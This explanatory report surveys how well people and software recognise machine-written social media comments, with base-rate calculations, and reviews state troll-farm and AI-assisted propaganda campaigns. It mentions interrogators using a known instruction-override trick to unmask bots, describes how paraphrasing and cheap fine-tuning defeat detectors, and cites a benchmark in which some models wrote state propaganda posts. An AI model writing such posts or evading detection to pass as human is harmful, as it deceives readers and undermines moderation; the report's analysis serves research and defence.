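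A program can need very little to pass as human. People chose Eliza as the human 23% of the time, even though they knew that one partner was a machine and had a real person to compare it with. Eliza is the same kind of program that kept a stranger in Iowa typing in 1989.

Most interrogators made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Interrogators were most often right when they tested the other side with a bizarre remark or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, but few did either. Both are awkward in a real argument. If the opponent is human, a sudden nonsensical remark looks like mockery and implies that they are a machine, an accusation that has driven people out of AskHistorians.

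GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, is the newest model in any of these tests. More capable models have come out since, and there is no reason to think they are easier to spot if their operators try to hide them.

### Whether practice helps

Jones and Bergen found that neither how often participants used chatbots nor how much they said they knew about language models consistently predicted how accurately they recognised one. Confidence was also an unreliable guide, since students who thought they were good at the task tended to do better at it, but online workers who thought so did not.

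The other tests also give little sign that a minority of people are unusually good at telling humans from machines. In the study by Radivojevic and colleagues, 54 people classified all five replies correctly in one of their two threads, and two people did so in both. If all 1,095 participants had guessed by tossing a coin, about 66 would have had one perfect thread and about one would have had two. In the Collective Turing Test, 58 of the 203 participants scored at least 80%. Each made about six judgements, so roughly 51 would have scored that high by luck even if everyone had the same 61% chance of being right.

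Those tests collected few judgements per person, which makes real skill hard to detect, and they used short texts. Someone who edits a chatbot's prose for a living may know habits that don't show in eight chat messages but would show in a 226-word comment, and more clearly across an account's whole history. Experienced moderators can see that history, though those at AskHistorians have still banned real people by mistake.

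### How many replies before doubt sets in

None of these experiments measured how long an unsuspecting person argues before starting to wonder. A rough calculation is possible from the accuracy figures. Suppose that each reply leaves the reader with an impression, either "machine" or "human", which is right with probability *a*. If *k* more impressions have pointed to a machine than to a human, then

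odds of a machine now = odds at the start × (*a* / (1 − *a*))^*k*

If *a* is 61%, the figure from the side-by-side threads, each extra "machine" impression multiplies the odds that a commenter is a machine by about 1.56. That figure is probably too high for someone who sees only one side. If 5% of commenters are machines, the odds start at 1 to 19, and *k* has to reach seven before the commenter is more likely to be a machine than a person.

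Where machines are a minority of commenters, a reader who judges each reply correctly 61% of the time may need seven more machine-like impressions than human-like ones before a commenter is more likely to be a machine than a person. If every reply seemed machine-like, that would take seven replies, and the reader would have spent 72 minutes answering the first six, at 12 minutes each. But some replies from a machine will seem human, so the lead grows by only 0.22 per reply on average. Reaching seven then takes about 32 replies and more than six hours of answering, and hardly anyone argues with a stranger for that long. Where half of the commenters are machines, a single machine-like impression is enough.

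The formula assumes that each reply brings fresh evidence. In the threads studied by Bouleimen and colleagues, people who read 16 comments did no better than people who read one, which suggests that replies often add none. If so, even 32 replies may not be enough. But real opponents also leave clues that the tests removed, such as how often and when they post.

A suspicious person can also check, but that takes time too. Participants in the study by Radivojevic and colleagues took only about six minutes to judge ten replies and answer some questions about them, but their accuracy was just 42%. Questioning an opponent as Jones and Bergen's interrogators did takes about four minutes, a third of the time needed to write an answer. The interrogators were wrong almost three times out of four when they faced GPT-4.5 with a persona.

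Reading the opponent's past comments is more promising. An account that claimed to be a nurse on Monday and a bricklayer on Thursday would be easy to dismiss, and Jaidka and Ahmed's figures suggest that the Zurich accounts made such claims in four comments out of ten. But each account had about 46 comments in the archive, and reading them all would take around 40 minutes, longer than writing three answers. A campaign could also post its next reply from a new account with its own history.

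A correct verdict doesn't end a public dispute either, because the people reading along may still take the machine for a person.

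## Can software find machine-written comments and coordinated accounts?

If software could identify machine-written comments before anyone read them, people would not waste time answering them. Programs called detectors estimate from the words alone whether a language model wrote a text. Other software looks at how accounts behave and largely ignores the text they post. Both work better on a whole account than on a single comment.

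### Three ways to judge a text

A trained classifier learns from texts that its developers have labelled as human or machine, and scores new texts by how closely they resemble the machine ones, so its accuracy depends on those examples. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested two existing classifiers in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text higher than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers' AUC was 0.999 and 0.974 on the kind of text they had learned from, but only 0.620 and 0.582 on tweets from real AI-powered bots.

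Statistical detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability and usually chooses a likely one, whereas people choose unlikely words more often. The detector uses its own language model to check how likely each word in the text was. Fast-DetectGPT compares a text's probability with that of slightly altered versions, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models.

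Detectors that use a language model to measure probabilities often work best with the model that wrote the text, which a defender rarely has. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained a small Llama model further on tweets and kept two versions, the second trained on more tweets from the same collection. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.815 on the first version's tweets when it used that version to measure probabilities, and 0.690 when it used the second.

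A watermark is a hidden pattern that software adds while a model generates text. In one common design, each word determines a split of the vocabulary into two halves, and the software nudges the model to take its next word from the favoured half. A detector that can recreate the splits counts the favoured words. Human text should contain about 50%. If *g* of *n* words are favoured, the excess in standard deviations is

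*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

If a watermarked model picks favoured words 70% of the time, a 30-word comment will contain 21 of them on average, compared with 15 in human text. That gives a *z* of 2.2, and about one human comment in 47 would contain at least 21 by chance. For a 226-word comment, the median length in the Zurich experiment, *z* is 6, and the chance of a human comment scoring that high is about one in a billion.

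Short comments weaken the other two methods for a similar reason. A comment such as "Do you have a source for that?" is predictable whether a person or a model writes it. Editing and paraphrasing change the words that all three methods rely on, and each replaced word moves a watermark's count back towards 50%. Dawkins and colleagues found that GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right about 95% of the time when GPT-4o had written tweets from a description, but only 69% when GPT-4o had reworded a person's tweet. Two more rounds of rewording raised accuracy to 78%, probably because less of the person's own wording was left.

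Watermarks also need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, which is why *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) calls them unsuitable for adversarial settings. Someone who runs a free model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

### Accuracy on social media posts

Trokhymovych and colleagues built their test from 73,521 real messages on Reddit and Telegram. Two language models imitated each author, replying at the same point in the same thread and at about the same length. The table gives AUC scores by message length and for tweets from real bots.

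| Detector | Under 50 characters | 50–150 | Over 150 | Real bots' tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Classifier trained on these imitations | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The classifier did well on imitations like those it had trained on and much worse on real bots. Those bots were also easy cases, because their posts had revealed that they were bots and they predated today's better models. Every detector tested had more trouble catching imitations when the models were given examples of an author's earlier replies.

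In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) got better results detecting machine-written one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier trained on each model's output was right at least 85% of the time, and 70–80% of the time after the researchers optimised the replies to seem more human. Replies on X were the hardest to classify. Across the platforms, replies optimised to avoid detection also strayed further from what the real user had said. This matters to someone impersonating a particular person, but a reply can waste people's time even if it misses the point.

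Classifiers do worse when the sender uses a private model. Dawkins and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 2,000 ordinary tweets, and GPTZero's accuracy on its output fell to 49%, no better than guessing. A classifier trained on tweets from that same model reached only 72%. The extra training cost at most $26 for any of the models they tried, so a small campaign could afford it.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

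The rate of false positives, human texts that a detector labels machine-written, varies even more between tests. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human texts from a standard benchmark through the detectors GPTZero and Pangram. Neither flagged any, though the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested a detector built for social media on posts about disasters. It flagged 39.0% of the machine texts and 37.8% of the human ones, which makes it nearly useless for such posts. Llama, a general language model, did no better, flagging 13.3% of machine texts and 19.2% of human ones.

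Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.01% for one of its commercial models, according to The Decoder. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, ran EditLens, a free model that Pangram helped develop, on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT. It classed 6.56% of them as AI-generated. This does not refute Pangram's claim, which is about a different model, but a moderator using the free model cannot rely on the claimed rate.

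The rate at which a detector flags human writing on one site may not hold on another. Chambers and Kelley ran an old OpenAI detector on nearly 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of the posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of the rest. Dawkins and colleagues tested a version of the same detector on an even mix of tweets by humans and by GPT-4o, and it was right 38% of the time. Accuracy that low means it flagged at least 24% of the human tweets.

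People writing in a second language may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because they often rely on common words and standard phrases, which statistical detectors rate as predictable. Dawkins and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues as evidence of this bias, but did not test for it themselves. In Wu and colleagues' data, English posts from Bangladesh, Pakistan and India had higher average AI scores than those from the United States and Britain. People in those three countries may use AI more, or the detector may misclassify their English as machine-written. Comparing scores for posts written in the same countries before ChatGPT would help show which explanation is right.

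Detectors also miss more machine-written text in some languages than in others. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that Binoculars caught only about 15% of machine text in languages other than English. The best classifier in Trokhymovych and colleagues' test scored 0.98 in English and 0.73 in Chinese.

### What a flag is worth

A moderator needs to know how many of the flagged comments really come from machines, and that depends on how common machine comments are. If machines write a share *p* of all comments, and the detector flags a share *s* of machine comments and a share *f* of human ones, then

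share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose machines write 5% of a forum's 10,000 comments, and the forum's detector catches 90% of the machine-written ones. If it also flags 1% of human comments, 83% of the comments it flags are machine-written. If it flags 5% of human comments, that share falls to 49%. The table also includes a forum where machines write half of the comments, and the first forum using the detector from the disaster test.

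| Machine share | Machine comments caught | False positives | Machine comments flagged | Human comments flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 39.0% | 37.8% | 195 | 3,591 | 5% |

Like a suspicious reader, a detector that works tolerably in a badly flooded forum can be wrong half the time in a quiet one.

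A second check helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If each check has a 5% false positive rate, requiring both to agree would flag 405 machine comments and about 24 human ones, so 94% of flags would be right. Two text detectors may not be enough, because Visokay and colleagues found the errors of Pangram's commercial and free models too closely related to treat the models as separate evidence. An account's behavior is a better candidate for the second check.

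### Judging behaviour

Early bots posted too often and at suspiciously regular times, and they had odd networks of followers. Botometer, the tool that many Twitter users consulted, combined these clues with some analysis of the text. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that such tools have become less effective, partly because platforms now restrict the data and AI-powered bots write more like people.

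Machine-written text weakens searches for copied text more than it weakens other detection methods. LinkedIn has said that it looks for "exact or near-exact duplicate content", according to InsideHook's *Does LinkedIn Have a Generative AI Problem?*. Varied wording defeats both this kind of search and lists of known spam. But fifty differently worded replies still need accounts to post them, and they still appear in the same thread, arguing the same side. The accounts may share a device, a network address or a payment card, which only the platform can see. They may also follow and repost one another. Spreading the replies over several days hides the coordinated timing, but it gives the target longer to answer.

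Some operators are also careless with the text. Icard and colleagues studied 84 French-language websites from a pro-Russian campaign and found leftover instructions to a language model on 50 of them. Nearly 10% of the articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% in a collection of articles from the ordinary French press.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for improbable agreement, which needs careful interpretation. Suppose a forum has 1,000 active threads and two accounts each comment in ten of them. If both chose at random, the chance that they would share five or more threads is about 1 in 130 million. But 100,000 such accounts make about five billion pairs, so about 38 pairs would overlap that much by luck. Real people also don't choose threads at random. Residents on the same mailing list may all comment on a planning page within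 an hour and say much the same thing.

Olejnik (2025) suggests in *AI Propaganda factories with language models* that excessive consistency across many contexts may be another clue that an account is automated. In the study, small models played eight political characters in 180 ChangeMyView discussions. They kept to their assigned views, and replying to a counter-argument made them more extreme. Such consistency may equally point to a stubborn person, and stubborn people are common in online disputes.

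Machine-written text is also easier to detect across a whole account, because errors on single messages partly cancel out. One of Trokhymovych and colleagues' classifiers scored 0.72 on single tweets from the real bots, but about 0.97 when it averaged 20 tweets per account and 0.99 with all available tweets. Twenty tweets is still a lot in an argument, since someone who answers half of the replies they get has spent an hour after about ten. The method would protect that person only if the bot had already posted elsewhere, and it fails if each reply comes from a new account.

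Independent figures on behavioural detection are scarce because outsiders rarely learn which accounts were coordinated. LinkedIn says it blocked billions of automated comment attempts within a few months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). Reddit had removed most of the Zurich accounts before their operators came forward. Neither company has said how many real people it also blocked.

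### How much of Reddit and X is machine-written

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) provides the most careful count of machine-written comments on Reddit, and one of the lowest. The study used Fast-DetectGPT to check 9 million long comments from 51 communities between 2022 and 2024. In the discussion group, which included r/politics and r/ChangeMyView, the detector flagged at most 1.28% of comments in any month. The highest shares elsewhere were between 3% and 9%. The paper also cites an earlier estimate of 2.5% for Reddit posts.

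Pangram's figures for 2026 are higher. They cover about a million posts on five platforms and come from users of its browser extension who agreed to share their data, according to PPC Land. Its rival Originality AI put the machine-written share of longer LinkedIn posts at 54%, as IBTimes UK's *AI Has Silently Taken Over LinkedIn* reported. Cyabra claimed that at times, including debate week, inauthentic accounts posted up to one in four replies on X about the Georgia governor's race. It did not identify who ran them, according to WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026).

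| Estimate | Material | Share |
|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | Long Reddit comments in discussion communities, 2022–24 | at most 1.28% in any month |
| Pangram | Reddit posts, April–June 2026 | 3% of short posts, 13% of long ones |
| Pangram | X posts, April–June 2026 | 9% and 29% |
| Pangram | LinkedIn posts, April–June 2026 | 30% and 41% |
| Wu and colleagues | LinkedIn posts, June 2025–February 2026 | 23% flagged |
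| Originality AI | Longer LinkedIn posts | 54% |
| Cyabra | Replies on X about one election | up to 25%, from inauthentic accounts |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Pangram excluded posts under 50 words, and the posts it calls "short" have 50 to 250 words. La Cava and colleagues kept only comments of at least 250 tokens, about a quarter of those they had collected. Most replies in a typical argument would be too short for either study to count. Pangram's volunteers had also installed an AI detector, so what they read may not be typical. Cyabra counted accounts it considered fake, whether a person or a machine wrote their replies.

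The cut-off matters just as much. La Cava and colleagues flagged a comment only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that a machine wrote it. Lowering the cut-off to 95% doubled their estimate. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that, of the models tested, Fast-DetectGPT could reliably recognise only GPT-4o's comments, so a count based on it may miss many machine-written comments.

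Some of the counts also include the detector's mistakes. A correction is possible for anyone who knows the error rates:

true share = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

The detector flagged 23.16% of Wu and colleagues' LinkedIn posts, and its false positive rate, *f*, is 6.56%. The true share of machine-written posts is then about 18% if the detector catches all of them and 20% if it catches 90%. On r/politics, a false positive rate of 1.28% would account for the whole peak even if no comments were machine-written. La Cava and colleagues found some apparent machine text on r/teenagers from before ChatGPT and attributed it to earlier software because it was repetitive and lacked punctuation, though teenagers may have written some of it.

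Visokay and colleagues made a fuller correction of this kind for the whole web, using two detectors and estimating false positives from pages dating from before 2022. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports a separate estimate that about half of new articles are mainly AI-generated. Both can be right, since the first covers all existing pages and the second only new articles. For replies in political arguments, the figures are much too uncertain to establish whether 1% or 10% come from machines.

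### Why a person still decides appeals

Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detector for automatic bans and say a person should review any punishment. Even a very accurate detector gives only a probability, and someone who wrote their own comment will want a stronger reason for removing it.

The verdict can also depend on which version of the software the moderator uses, so a user could fairly ask for a check with another version. Pew Research Center compared the free and commercial Pangram models on web pages and found that they agreed in 96% of cases. That figure is high largely because both models class the great majority of pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both models flagged about the same number of pages, they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that at least one of them flagged.

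A correct result may not settle the appeal either. Schneier and Sanders think it is good that AI gives ordinary citizens the writing help that rich people could always hire, but they object when lobbyists use it to write many letters and pass them off as the views of individuals. A detector could give both kinds of letter the same score, so the moderator has to find out whether a real person holds the opinion and whether the forum's rules allow the help they had. Rereading the comment won't answer these questions, because people are bad at telling the two apart, so the moderator needs to check the account's history or write to its owner.

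If each appeal takes ten minutes, appeals over the 95 human comments flagged in the first row of the base-rate table would take volunteers about 16 hours, and appeals over the 475 in the second row about 79 hours. These figures assume that only people appeal. A language model can write an appeal as easily as a comment, and if bot operators appealed too, the second figure would rise to 154 hours.

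## What troll farms and state campaigns have tried and achieved

Readers and software both miss some fake accounts, so it matters what those accounts achieve. Governments have run large posting operations for more than a decade, and leaks and account closures have let researchers study a few of them unusually closely. These campaigns may aim to persuade people, distract them or exhaust them, but the best-known studies of their effects on the public measured persuasion.

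### Leaked emails from a Chinese district

The estimate that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year starts from the emails of one district. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. The archive was a disorganized mix of screenshots, spreadsheets and attachments, and journalists had extracted only a few examples. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found 43,757 posts in it. More than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, had sent in copies of their posts to claim credit. Almost all the writers were government employees, and the researchers found no sign that software had written any of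 the posts.

In a random sample of 200 posts, none taunted a foreign country or took a side on anything controversial. Across the whole archive, about 80% of posts were cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs, and another 14% offered praise or suggestions without arguing. Officials might have reported only their cheerful posts to the office, so the researchers also looked up 498 of the accounts on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, and estimated that argument made up about 6% of everything those accounts had posted.

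Chinese internet users expected paid commentators to be argumentative. In the researchers' sample, 65% of the posts by people accused of being paid commentators were taunts or arguments. The accused included a comedian and a blogger known for criticising the government. As on Twitter, people seem to have accused whoever argued with them, although the real commentators rarely argued with anyone.

The real posts came in bursts. The largest burst, more than 18,000 posts, came around Qingming, a festival for honouring the dead that has often been a focus for protest. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the Zhanggong authorities circulated an email about them at 5.30 p.m. By 8 p.m. they were reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

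King and colleagues found similar content in other parts of China. To check that they had identified the right accounts there, they complimented each owner on a comment and asked, in the government's own polite terms, whether the owner had experience guiding public opinion. Of those who answered, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of the commentators identified in the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

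To estimate the national total, the researchers looked for accounts that officials seemed to use only for this work. They found 202 in the archive and 829 more in the same district, assumed that the archive had missed posts in the same proportion, and scaled up by the number of internet users.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in Zhanggong in a year | 30,215 × 1,031 / 202 | 154,216 |
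| Posts per internet user there | 154,216 / (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi province | 0.531 × about 20 million users | 10.65 million |
| Posts in China | (10.65 million / 14.68 million users) × 617.58 million users | 448 million |

The calculation uses two figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi, about 20 million and 14.68 million. Using the same figure in both places would give a national total of about 328 million. Both totals depend on one district being typical of the country's 2,862 divisions at that level, so the estimate is useful mainly as an order of magnitude.

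About 212 million of the posts went to commercial sites, which carried some 80 billion posts a year. That is about one in 380. The paper gives one in 178, a figure you get only by counting all 448 million posts. Spread evenly, so few posts would hardly distract anyone, which may be one reason they were posted in bursts.

The Chinese government had enough labour to have its officials argue with critics until the critics gave up, but King and colleagues think it had good reason not to. Online complaints help the central government see which local leaders are doing badly, so it tolerates a great deal of criticism. It worries about crowds in the street, and when one seems likely to form, it tries to distract people by flooding the internet with posts on other subjects. This counts against the idea that a state with plenty of paid posters will naturally use them to wear critics down in debate.

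Other campaigns may have more reason to argue, because China can also delete critics' posts and so has less need to tire the critics out. King and colleagues add that other bodies, such as the Communist Youth League, may run operations that work differently. The researchers could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

### Bots and the Russian opposition

Russian bots followed a broadly similar pattern. Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022), in *Why Botter*, collected about 32 million tweets on Russian politics from 2015 to 2018 and identified 1,516 clearly pro-government bots. They compared ordinary days with days when there was a street protest of at least 1,000 people, and with days when 15 accounts belonging to activists, independent journalists and sympathetic media posted at least five times their usual number of tweets.

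| Change in the bots' behaviour | Street protest | Burst of opposition tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets per bot | about a quarter of a tweet more | about one more |
| Variety of accounts they retweeted | wider | wider, by about twice as much |
| Tweets mentioning Vladimir Putin | fewer | about half a tweet more per bot |
| Tweets mentioning Alexei Navalny | very slightly more | barely different from random days |

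When bots post more, and on more subjects, opposition news becomes harder to find. Stukal and colleagues had also expected the bots to attack Navalny, the best-known opposition leader, because mass threats and slander could scare people away from supporting him. That tactic would have been much closer to attrition, but the bots made few such attacks.

Together, the 1,516 bots produced about 1,500 extra tweets on a day of heavy opposition activity. Another estimate puts the number of pro-government bots in those years at around 30,000, so the real number of extra tweets was probably much higher. The method also detected crude bots more easily than sophisticated ones. One crude bot, named Yermolay, had posted more than 12,000 tweets and had six followers.

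Stukal and colleagues suggest that some owners kept such bots running to impress the government more than the public. A businessman might run bots to show loyalty, and officials under pressure to be active on social media might use them to improve their figures. On the Instagram accounts of Russia's regional governors, bots made up between 13% and 63% of the followers. A large number of posts is therefore weak evidence that the people paying for them had seen them work.

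Only 27% of the bots in Russian political discussion on Twitter were pro-government, while 24% seemed friendly to the government's opponents and the rest were neutral. The study measured what bots did, not how people reacted, so it cannot show whether any opposition supporter stopped reading or posting.

### How the Internet Research Agency worked

The Internet Research Agency aimed much of its work at Americans. Around the 2016 election, it had 400 people producing blogs, memes, comments and tweets under invented identities, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. The team posted across 470 pages, accounts and groups, and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height. That is two or three items per person a week, far below the hourly output that press reports describe, so the count must leave out much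 of what the staff wrote.

*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) summarises earlier research on the agency's aims. According to that research, staff posed as caricatures of Republicans and Democrats to make each party's supporters think worse of the other's. They spent months blending into online communities before trying to influence them. They also sent African-American voters negative messages about Hillary Clinton, apparently to discourage them from voting. This last aim resembles attrition because it succeeds when people give up, but people who give up voting can still argue online.

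Few of the agency's tweets were replies. Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues (2020) examined almost 8.8 million tweets, posted by 3,479 accounts between 2009 and 2018, in *Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact*. About 6% were replies, sent to some 83,000 users, an average of just over six per user in nine years. At 12 minutes per answer, it would have taken the average user a little over an hour to answer them all.

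Contact of all kinds was very uneven. A few accounts, such as Donald Trump's, received a great deal, so some people may have faced far more than six replies. But the typical recipient got far too few to be worn down.

Among heavily contacted users with fewer than 5,000 followers, 46% replied to the agency's accounts or mentioned them, compared with 18% of those with more followers. The difference fits Scott Alexander's observation that well-known people filter out strangers, and it suggests that ordinary users would be easier targets for a campaign meant to wear people down.

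### Two studies that found no effect on Americans

In October and November 2017, for a different experiment, Bail and colleagues twice surveyed Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. Twitter later identified the agency's accounts for them, so they could check which of their 1,239 respondents had come into contact with one. They compared 44 people whose first contact fell between the two surveys with 1,106 who had no contact. Contact made no detectable difference to any of six measures, which covered hostility towards the other party, political ideology and the political accounts that people followed.

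By then Twitter had already removed many of the trolls, so the researchers also looked at ideology over a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018. They still found no effect, with up to 213 people in the group that had interacted with trolls. Even among respondents who had interacted with trolls, only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets involved them.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) studied the 2016 campaign in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users before and during the campaign and collected the posts in their timelines. In the last month before the election, the average timeline received about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

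One per cent of users, about 15 people in the sample, accounted for 70% of all exposure to the Russian posts. That works out at well over 100 Russian posts a day in each of their timelines, though a timeline includes posts the user never scrolled down to. In the final month, the median user received no Russian posts.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's opinions, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or how they voted. On 17 of 18 measures of opinion and perceived polarisation, they could rule out an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. They estimated a fall in support for Trump of 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78.

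This is good evidence that the tweets did little to persuade the people who received them, but it is not proof, because neither team could assign exposure at random. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* argues that the people who saw the agency's posts already differed from those who did not, which can distort estimates of the effect.

### Why a null result on opinions does not test exhaustion

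Someone who gives up arguing about immigration may keep the same opinion, party and vote, so almost everything these two teams measured could have stayed the same while people dropped out of the debate.

Each study has one measure that comes closer to capturing exhaustion. Bail and colleagues counted the political accounts that respondents followed, because earlier research had suggested that contact with trolls might lead people to detach themselves from politics. But this count would miss a tired person who stopps posting but keeps reading. Eady and colleagues checked whether exposed users abandoned their preferred candidate by voting for someone else or not voting at all. Not voting is a form of withdrawal, but a much bigger step than leaving a thread.

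The size of Bail and colleagues' sample also limits what the study could detect. With groups of 44 and 1,106, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least 0.43 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research. Trolls may also wear down a few people severely and most people not at all. If contact with trolls drove one person in fifty out of political debate, a group of 44 would contain about one such person, and 41% of such groups would contain none. The group's average would barely change, but losing that one person could matter a lot to a public dispute if they had been answering everybody.

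The null results also call for caution because the posts mostly reached people the trolls had no reason to exhaust. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents did, and trolls working for Trump's election could not exhaust his opponents by posting to his supporters. The campaign hardly attempted attrition, at least on Twitter, so the null results are weak evidence of what a campaign that did attempt it would achieve.

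Eady and colleagues also point out that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a reaction in the country it targets. For example, it might make Americans who disagree suspicious of each other.

### Looking for people who fell silent

Dutta and colleagues came closer to measuring withdrawal, because they counted how much people tweeted before and after their first contact with the agency. They focused on users whom its accounts had replied to, mentioned and retweeted, and found that activity rose in every group.

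| Users | Average tweets a month, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 followers, responded to trolls | 430 | 580 |
| Fewer than 5,000 followers, did not respond | 366 | 395 |
| 5,000 followers or more, responded to trolls | 804 | 993 |
| 5,000 followers or more, did not respond | 546 | 618 |

These numbers should have fallen if the trolls were exhausting the typical person they contacted. They rose instead, but that doesn't show that trolls made people tweet more. An election was approaching, and trolls may have noticed people who were already becoming more active. Dutta and colleagues collected a random sample of other users, but those users had no date of first contact, so their activity couldn't be compared before and after. The researchers present their results only as correlations.

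The data also leave out the people most relevant to attrition. The researchers could not retrieve tweets from about 5,200 of the 15,929 heavily contacted accounts, or a third, because the accounts were deleted, private or otherwise inaccessible. That third would include anyone who had closed an account to get away from trolls, as well as people who left for other reasons and accounts that Twitter had suspended. The averages describe the accounts that remained accessible, and they could rise even if trolls had driven out a substantial minority.

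These users also had little contact with the agency. Half had eight contacts or fewer, and on average about 500 days passed between the first contact and the last. This was very different from the abuse that drove Lindy West off Twitter. To test whether trolls silence journalists or activists, researchers would have to list the targets before the abuse began, so that they could still count those who left.

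Russian public holidays offer another possible test of whether trolls suppress critics. The agency's trolls were employees, and their trolling declined on those days. If they were suppressing a group of critics, the critics might post a little more freely during the holidays. This would detect only short-term effects, since people who had closed their accounts would not reopen them for a few days. The test would also fail with AI agents, which can post as much on holidays as on any other day.

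### What changed when propagandists adopted language models

Morgan Wack and colleagues documented one operation's switch to a language model. Their paper, *Generative Propaganda*, has the same title as the interview study of influencers and political consultants. It concerns DC Weekly, a website that belonged to a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other outlets almost word for word. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten versions, and one of that day's articles still carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

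Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in an earlier, busier period. They excluded the two months just before the switch because output had dropped then, and including them would have exaggerated the effect. Other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time.

The site also began to draw on a wider range of sources, including Fox News and Russian state media, because the model could translate an article or give it the desired slant. Articles about guns and crime became more prominent, even after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Although the operation had increased its output, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones in a survey experiment.

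Most of this output was probably there to make the site look like a real news outlet. The operation planted more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about corruption in Ukraine, among thousands of automatically rewritten news articles. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated one that claimed President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. The operation got attention through a few carefully made stories and did not involve tiring people out in argument.

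The articles Icard and colleagues collected from a later pro-Russian campaign in France also offered slanted coverage more than debate. One contained a ten-point checklist that the model had evidently completed and left in the text. According to the checklist, the article condemned President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, spoke well of Vladimir Putin, and did not mention other media. The campaign's articles quoted other people about a third as often as the ordinary French press did.

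*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024 for the Pravda network, a pro-Kremlin group of about 150 websites. That is around 66 articles per site every day. Some observers think the network is writing mainly for future language models. If so, it hardly matters how many people read the articles.

Quelle and colleagues also tested whether 17 language models would write social media posts promoting harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. They did not tell the models where a claim came from or whether it was true. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on a claim at full strength or worse in 9% of responses, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, did so in about 91%. A propagandist needs only one model that complies, so safeguards in the others offer limited protection. The test covered only single posts, not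 sustained arguments with people who reply.

Quelle and colleagues cite reports from Google, Anthropic and Microsoft on state-backed misuse of the companies' own models. A company can see what an operator asks its model to write, but it sees much less of what happens next, because the reply usually appears on another company's platform. Even a full record of likes and views there would not show that a reader saw the reply and left the thread out of weariness.

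### Making a view look more common than it is

For *Generative Propaganda*, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The 35 in Taiwan, who included fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials, saw deception as one part of a broader effort to distort how common certain views appeared to be online.

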